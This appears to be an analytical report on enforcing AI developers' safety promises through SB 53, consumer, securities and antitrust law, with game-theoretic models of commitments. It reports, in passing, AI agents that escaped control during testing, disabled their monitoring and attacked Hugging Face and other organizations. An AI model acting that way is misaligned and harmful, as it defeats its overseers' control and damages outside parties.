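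SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its policy, which limits OpenAI's protection here. A judge might still set a small fine for an honest misreading, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit over the release is publicly known.

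Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is." OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but in August it said the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hinder OpenAI's competitors and help the company show regulators that it favored safety after the Hugging Face attack.

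### Suing over deceptive statements

Consumer protection law can still apply after a developer rewrites its safety policy. It covers what a company tells the public in advertisements or blog posts, and changing the policy later does not make an earlier false statement true. But a broken promise is not necessarily a lie. If a company sincerely promised an outside test and later changed its mind, officials would have to show that it kept advertising the test after dropping it or misled people in some other way.

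Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of "falsely assuring users it was safe" when ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence. PPC Land (2026) reported that the complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, as do the suits that eight other states filed in October.

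California's lawsuit more directly concerns the safety promises that developers make about their most capable models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

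A company spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major developer has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less, but that also carries legal risks, because the gap between 80 incidents and 27 would hurt OpenAI's defense more than the incidents it disclosed.

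Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law also covers violations of other statutes. One difficulty with SB 53 is its narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The July attack physically injured nobody and took place during a test of hacking skills.

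The Unfair Competition Law allows a fine of only $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. For 53 undisclosed incidents, the fine would be $132,500 for each defendant. If a court counted every misleading message to a customer, the fine could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting roughly 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the fine to $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and obey a court order to change its practices, which could cost it more than the fines.

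Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a Hawaii resident's lawsuit that asks a court to pause OpenAI's products in the state until the company carries out its own safety framework and restores its promise of 20 percent for safety research. If the judge agreed, those promises would become enforceable by court order, but judges rarely let one resident control a company's research budget.

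### Investors' claims

A stock market listing adds shareholders who can sue to recover their losses. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was false about something important to investors, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements a company makes after listing, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

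Suppose Anthropic had falsely claimed in its registration statement that outsiders tested every model, and investors had bought shares at $83. If news of the false claim then cut the price to $73, the company could owe those investors $10 a share, or $1 billion for every 100 million shares with a valid claim. This is a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. However, the money would go to those investors at the expense of the company's other shareholders, and the public would get nothing. If the share price did not fall, investors would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the untested model was.

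These rules encourage companies to describe their dangers frankly and their safeguards cautiously. In its registration statement, Anthropic wrote that it had created its Trust "to help ensure" responsible management, and that the Trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body with expertise in AI safety and other fields. Given the trustees' backgrounds, a plain statement that they had expertise in AI safety would have been less accurate and easier to attack in court.

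Mowshowitz noticed the same caution about larger dangers. He found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he read it, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access even if other developers did not, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after filing, it unilaterally delayed training its next model. Anthropic had therefore promised less in the filing than it was prepared to do, which reduces the risk that investors will sue it for overstatement but leaves the public with less to hold it to.

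The listing is probably only part of the explanation, because Anthropic had already replaced firm commitments with softer ones in February, eight months before it filed.

### Enforcement so far

The actions below concern developers' safety practices or what they told the public about them.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Target | Status on December 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project alleged a breach of SB 53 | OpenAI | No known lawsuit |
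| June | Florida sued over deception and harm to users | OpenAI and Altman | Pending |
| After the July attack | Alabama opened a consumer protection investigation | OpenAI | No known lawsuit |
| October | Eight states sued over ChatGPT's safety | OpenAI | Pending |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | No known lawsuit |
| October | The European Commission requested information | OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessing the replies |
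| November | California sued over unfair competition and public nuisance | OpenAI and its Foundation | Pending |

New York and Illinois could not yet have fined anyone for breaking a safety policy. No investor was publicly known to have sued Anthropic over the safety statements in its registration statement, but its shares had been trading for less than three weeks.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information (both reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It asked about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and about tests in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organizations. It also asked whether the models had attacked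 any organizations based in the EU.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the October inquiries as the first test of the EU's power to enforce its AI rules. The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the threat of a 3 percent fine will do little to make developers keep promises about how they test unreleased models.

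## Should a safety promise have a way out?

A developer can avoid a fine under California's SB 53 by rewriting its safety policy the day before it releases a model. Making such changes much harder would prevent this, but it would also stop developers from correcting mistaken promises. Whether a way out does more good than harm depends largely on who decides when to use it.

### Reasons to allow changes

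A rule written before anyone understands a danger may require the wrong action. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. By September 2026 he believed that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. Two developments had persuaded him: AI was speeding up the work of building the next AI, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A developer that had promised in 2023 to stop for exactly one year would have used up its pause when pausing was least useful.

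A careful developer that stops alone may also let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its general promise to pause. In November, Amodei made the same argument about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A body that can enforce a company's promise can also make mistakes. OpenAI's directors could not convince the staff that they were right to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Anthropic saw its Trust as an experiment and gave shareholders a way to overrule it.

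### Who decides that circumstances have changed?

These arguments depend on someone judging the new circumstances honestly. The judge is usually the developer, which earns money if it goes ahead with a release. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

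Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to government supervisors working inside banks. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, but evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave no test for this in that passage and left the judgment to Anthropic. Patell and Guest warn that a state's aims may change as it nears overwhelming power, and a company's might too.

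### Two developers and a failed test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B have each built a new model, and that testing the models properly would take ten more weeks. The two companies will earn $10 billion between them. They split it equally if they release at the same time, but a company that releases first takes $8 billion. Releasing an untested model also costs the company an average of $1 billion in lawsuits and repairs. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

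| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 7 |
| A releases | A 7, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

Each company earns $2 billion more by releasing, whatever the other does. Without promises, both therefore release and earn $4 billion, although both would earn $5 billion if they waited.

If A alone makes an unbreakable promise to wait, B releases and A's profit falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. The effect on the public depends on how much more harm B does as a result. Suppose A's untested model would do an average of $1 billion of harm to outsiders. B is less careful, so its model would do $3 billion of harm if the companies shared the market and $5 billion if B had most of it. Total harm is then $4 billion when both release and $5 billion when A waits, so A's promise increases it. But if B's harm rose only to $3.5 billion, A's promise would reduce the total by $0.5 billion.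 The argument against stopping alone therefore holds only if the extra harm from the careless company exceeds the harm that the careful one avoids.

We can use the same example to test the argument about mistaken rules. Suppose both companies have promised to wait for a passing score, and A's model fails. There is a 30 percent chance that the test is faulty and the model is harmless. If the failure is genuine, releasing the model would do $10 billion of harm. A gains $2 billion by releasing it in either case, so A has a reason to call the test faulty whatever it believes.

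| Who decides whether the test was faulty | Average cost of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because A cannot change the rule | $0.6 billion |
| A, which always releases | $7 billion |
| An outsider who is right 80 percent of the time | $1.52 billion |
| An outsider who is right 95 percent of the time | $0.38 billion |

Under the fixed rule, A loses $2 billion in the 30 percent of cases where the model was harmless. Letting A decide leads to $10 billion of harm in the other 70 percent. With these numbers, letting A decide is better than the fixed rule only if the test is wrong more than five times in six. A crude rule from 2023 might be that unreliable, but a test that experts have checked should not be. Requiring an outsider's consent improves on the fixed rule only if the outsider is right at least 92 percent of the time, so it is not automatically safer than having no way out.

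An outsider who feared blame might refuse every request. If B also kept its promise, the result would be the same as under a fixed rule, at a cost of $0.6 billion. If B had made no promise, A would lose $2 billion with each release and might eventually drop out of the race. One remedy is to let someone replace the outsider for future decisions but not overturn the current one. A company could then remove an incompetent panel, but not in time to release the model in dispute.

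### Designs between rigid and free

A promise can restrict changes without forbidding them. The examples below are the closest among the commitments already described.

| Design | Closest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider must consent | The California memorandum, which ends only if the attorney general and the OpenAI Foundation both agree | The outsider may be wrong or have other priorities |
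| A change takes effect after a delay | The 21 days' notice the Foundation must give the attorney general before certain changes | An emergency may not allow the wait |
| The developer may only tighten the promise | OpenAI's copyright indemnity in 2025, which it could not materially reduce without the customer's consent | A rule that is too strict stays in force |
| The promise expires on a set date | The agreement barring Anthropic's founders from selling some of their shares for up to 365 days | The danger may arrive after the date |
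| The promise depends on rivals doing the same | Anthropic's position before its listing, as Mowshowitz read it, that it would slow down only if the whole industry did | One careless rival can free everyone |

The notice, the indemnity and the share agreement do not concern the safety of any particular model, so they show that companies can tolerate such terms but not that the terms prevent dangerous releases.

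A long enough delay before a weaker policy takes effect removes the gain from releasing a model early. Suppose again that releasing a model ten weeks early, before a test is finished, is worth $50 million a week, or $500 million in total. If the developer had to wait 21 days, it would still gain seven weeks, worth $350 million. If it had to wait ten weeks or more, it would gain nothing, because the test would be finished by then. But if the model could never pass the test, a 90-day wait would cost the developer about $640 million, and after that it could sell the model for as long as it liked. Staff and officials would at least have had three months to object.

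A rule that developers can only tighten their safety policies would prevent the gradual weakening that Anthropic's policy went through. But developers would promise less at the start, and someone would have to decide what counts as tightening. For example, a new biological weapons test might be harder than the old one in some respects and easier in others.

Expiry dates suit promises whose stake may become too small to deter a breach. The $700 million bond in the earlier example would deter an early release worth $400 million this year, but not one worth $600 million next year. A one-year promise would prompt the developer to negotiate a new bond before the old one became too small, although the developer could also decline to renew the promise.

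A promise that lapses if any rival breaks its word is fragile. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If the promise requires only that at least four keep their word, the chance that it stays in force rises to 92 percent. The developer also shouldn't judge its rivals' conduct itself. Outside evaluators with access to every company could report whether each had kept the promise, without revealing any company's technical secrets.

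A developer could combine several of these designs. For example, it could be free to tighten its policy at once but have to wait 90 days to weaken it, unless an outsider consented to a faster change. This would allow for real emergencies without letting the developer declare one by itself.

### A model of joint promises

If A and B could make an enforceable promise to each other, both would wait and earn $5 billion. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such promises with a mathematical model of two developers racing for a prize.

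The race takes about 100 rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost it 1 unit, or skip them and move faster, by 50 percent in the main examples. The developers share 4 units of income per round, with more going to the faster one. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, and they split it if they tie. A developer that always skips precautions risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it had gained.

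If r is the chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round are

Both careful: 10,000/200 + 4/2 − 1 = 51

Both reckless: (1 − r) × (1.5 × 10,000/200 + 4/2) = (1 − r) × 77

With r at 50 percent, two reckless developers get 38.5 each. If a reckless developer races a careful one, the reckless one gets 76.2 and the careful one gets 0.6. As in the example of A and B, each does better by being reckless, but both would do better if both were careful.

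This conflict arises when r is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers are better off being reckless even when both are, so recklessness counts as desirable innovation in the model. Above 78 percent, developers tend to choose safety without any promise.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers can commit to safety before they race, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that declines may skip precautions without punishment. If it commits and then skips them, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. The model has 100 developers, which tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

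At low risk, most developers declined to commit and skipped precautions. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers committed, kept their word and punished partners that cheated. At higher risk, most acted safely without committing. When Han and colleagues instead modelled punishment for all recklessness, whether or not a developer had promised anything, effective punishment that put little burden on the punisher suppressed risk-taking even at low risk. Weak punishment left too much recklessness in the middle range. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

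These results depend on severe punishment. In the main case, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer, while the partner that punishes it loses only 0.3. When punishing slowed the partner as much as it slowed the cheat, some cheats survived. A $1 million fine would hardly slow a large AI company. In the model, breaches also come to light within about a round, but outsiders may take months to discover that a real developer skipped a test.

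The model's largest omission is the harm a disaster does to anyone other than the developer that caused it. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, two reckless developers average 69.3 units each per round, compared with 51 for two careful ones, so recklessness earns each developer an extra 1,830 units over 100 rounds. If a disaster also did more than 18,300 units of harm to outsiders, which is less than twice the prize, the expected harm would exceed that gain. The public might then want to slow down a race that counts as low-risk in the model.

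Han and colleagues focus on two developers and expect similar results with more. In an earlier version, however, the high-risk range in which developers chose safety by themselves disappeared as the number of competitors grew. Imitation in a population of 100 is also a rough guide to how six large companies would behave.

Developers in the model can refuse to make a promise, but they cannot amend one they have made. The results therefore support letting companies choose whether to commit, but not letting them rewrite a commitment when an AI model fails its test.

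### The antitrust problem

Han and colleagues suggested that developers could enforce their promises through legal contracts. In the United States, a contract between competitors to slow down could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They usually judge the rest under the "rule of reason," weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

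Section 1 does not apply to a company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did in November. A developer can therefore make a unilateral promise without risk under Section 1, but it takes a legal risk if it makes a joint promise with its rivals, even though the joint promise would hurt its business less.

Amodei anticipated this difficulty in September, when he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis responded favorably to his proposals the same day. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

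On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

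The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. It also cites Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His confirmation may help the plaintiffs more than the executives' praise for Amodei's essay, since companies can favor the same policy without agreeing to carry it out. But working together on safety doesn't necessarily mean the companies agreed to slow down.

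The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over an alleged AI slowdown want an injunction and triple damages. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Together they lose $600 million a year, so the companies could owe $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown. The plaintiffs would have trouble proving how fast the models would otherwise have improved. No court had certified the case as a class action by October 3 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

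### Would a waiver help?

The risk of an antitrust case could discourage useful cooperation that has little to do with slowing down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as examples. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

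According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. The administration criticized the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established companies from new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and argued that developers could hold safety talks without an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law allows more safety coordination than the debate suggests (*4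 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred binding regulation because developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

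Another panelist doubted that regulators may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The precedent is a bigger problem for an agreement to delay better models than for one to share test results, because sharing them need not restrict competition.

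The same panelist favored guidance over an exemption partly because the government can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. But a developer that relied on the guidance to join a five-year agreement could lose its protection after one year.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to add clear protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Justice Department can also tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. But neither guidelines nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

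A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another to slow down. Developers could lobby to weaken the law, but only legislators could change it.
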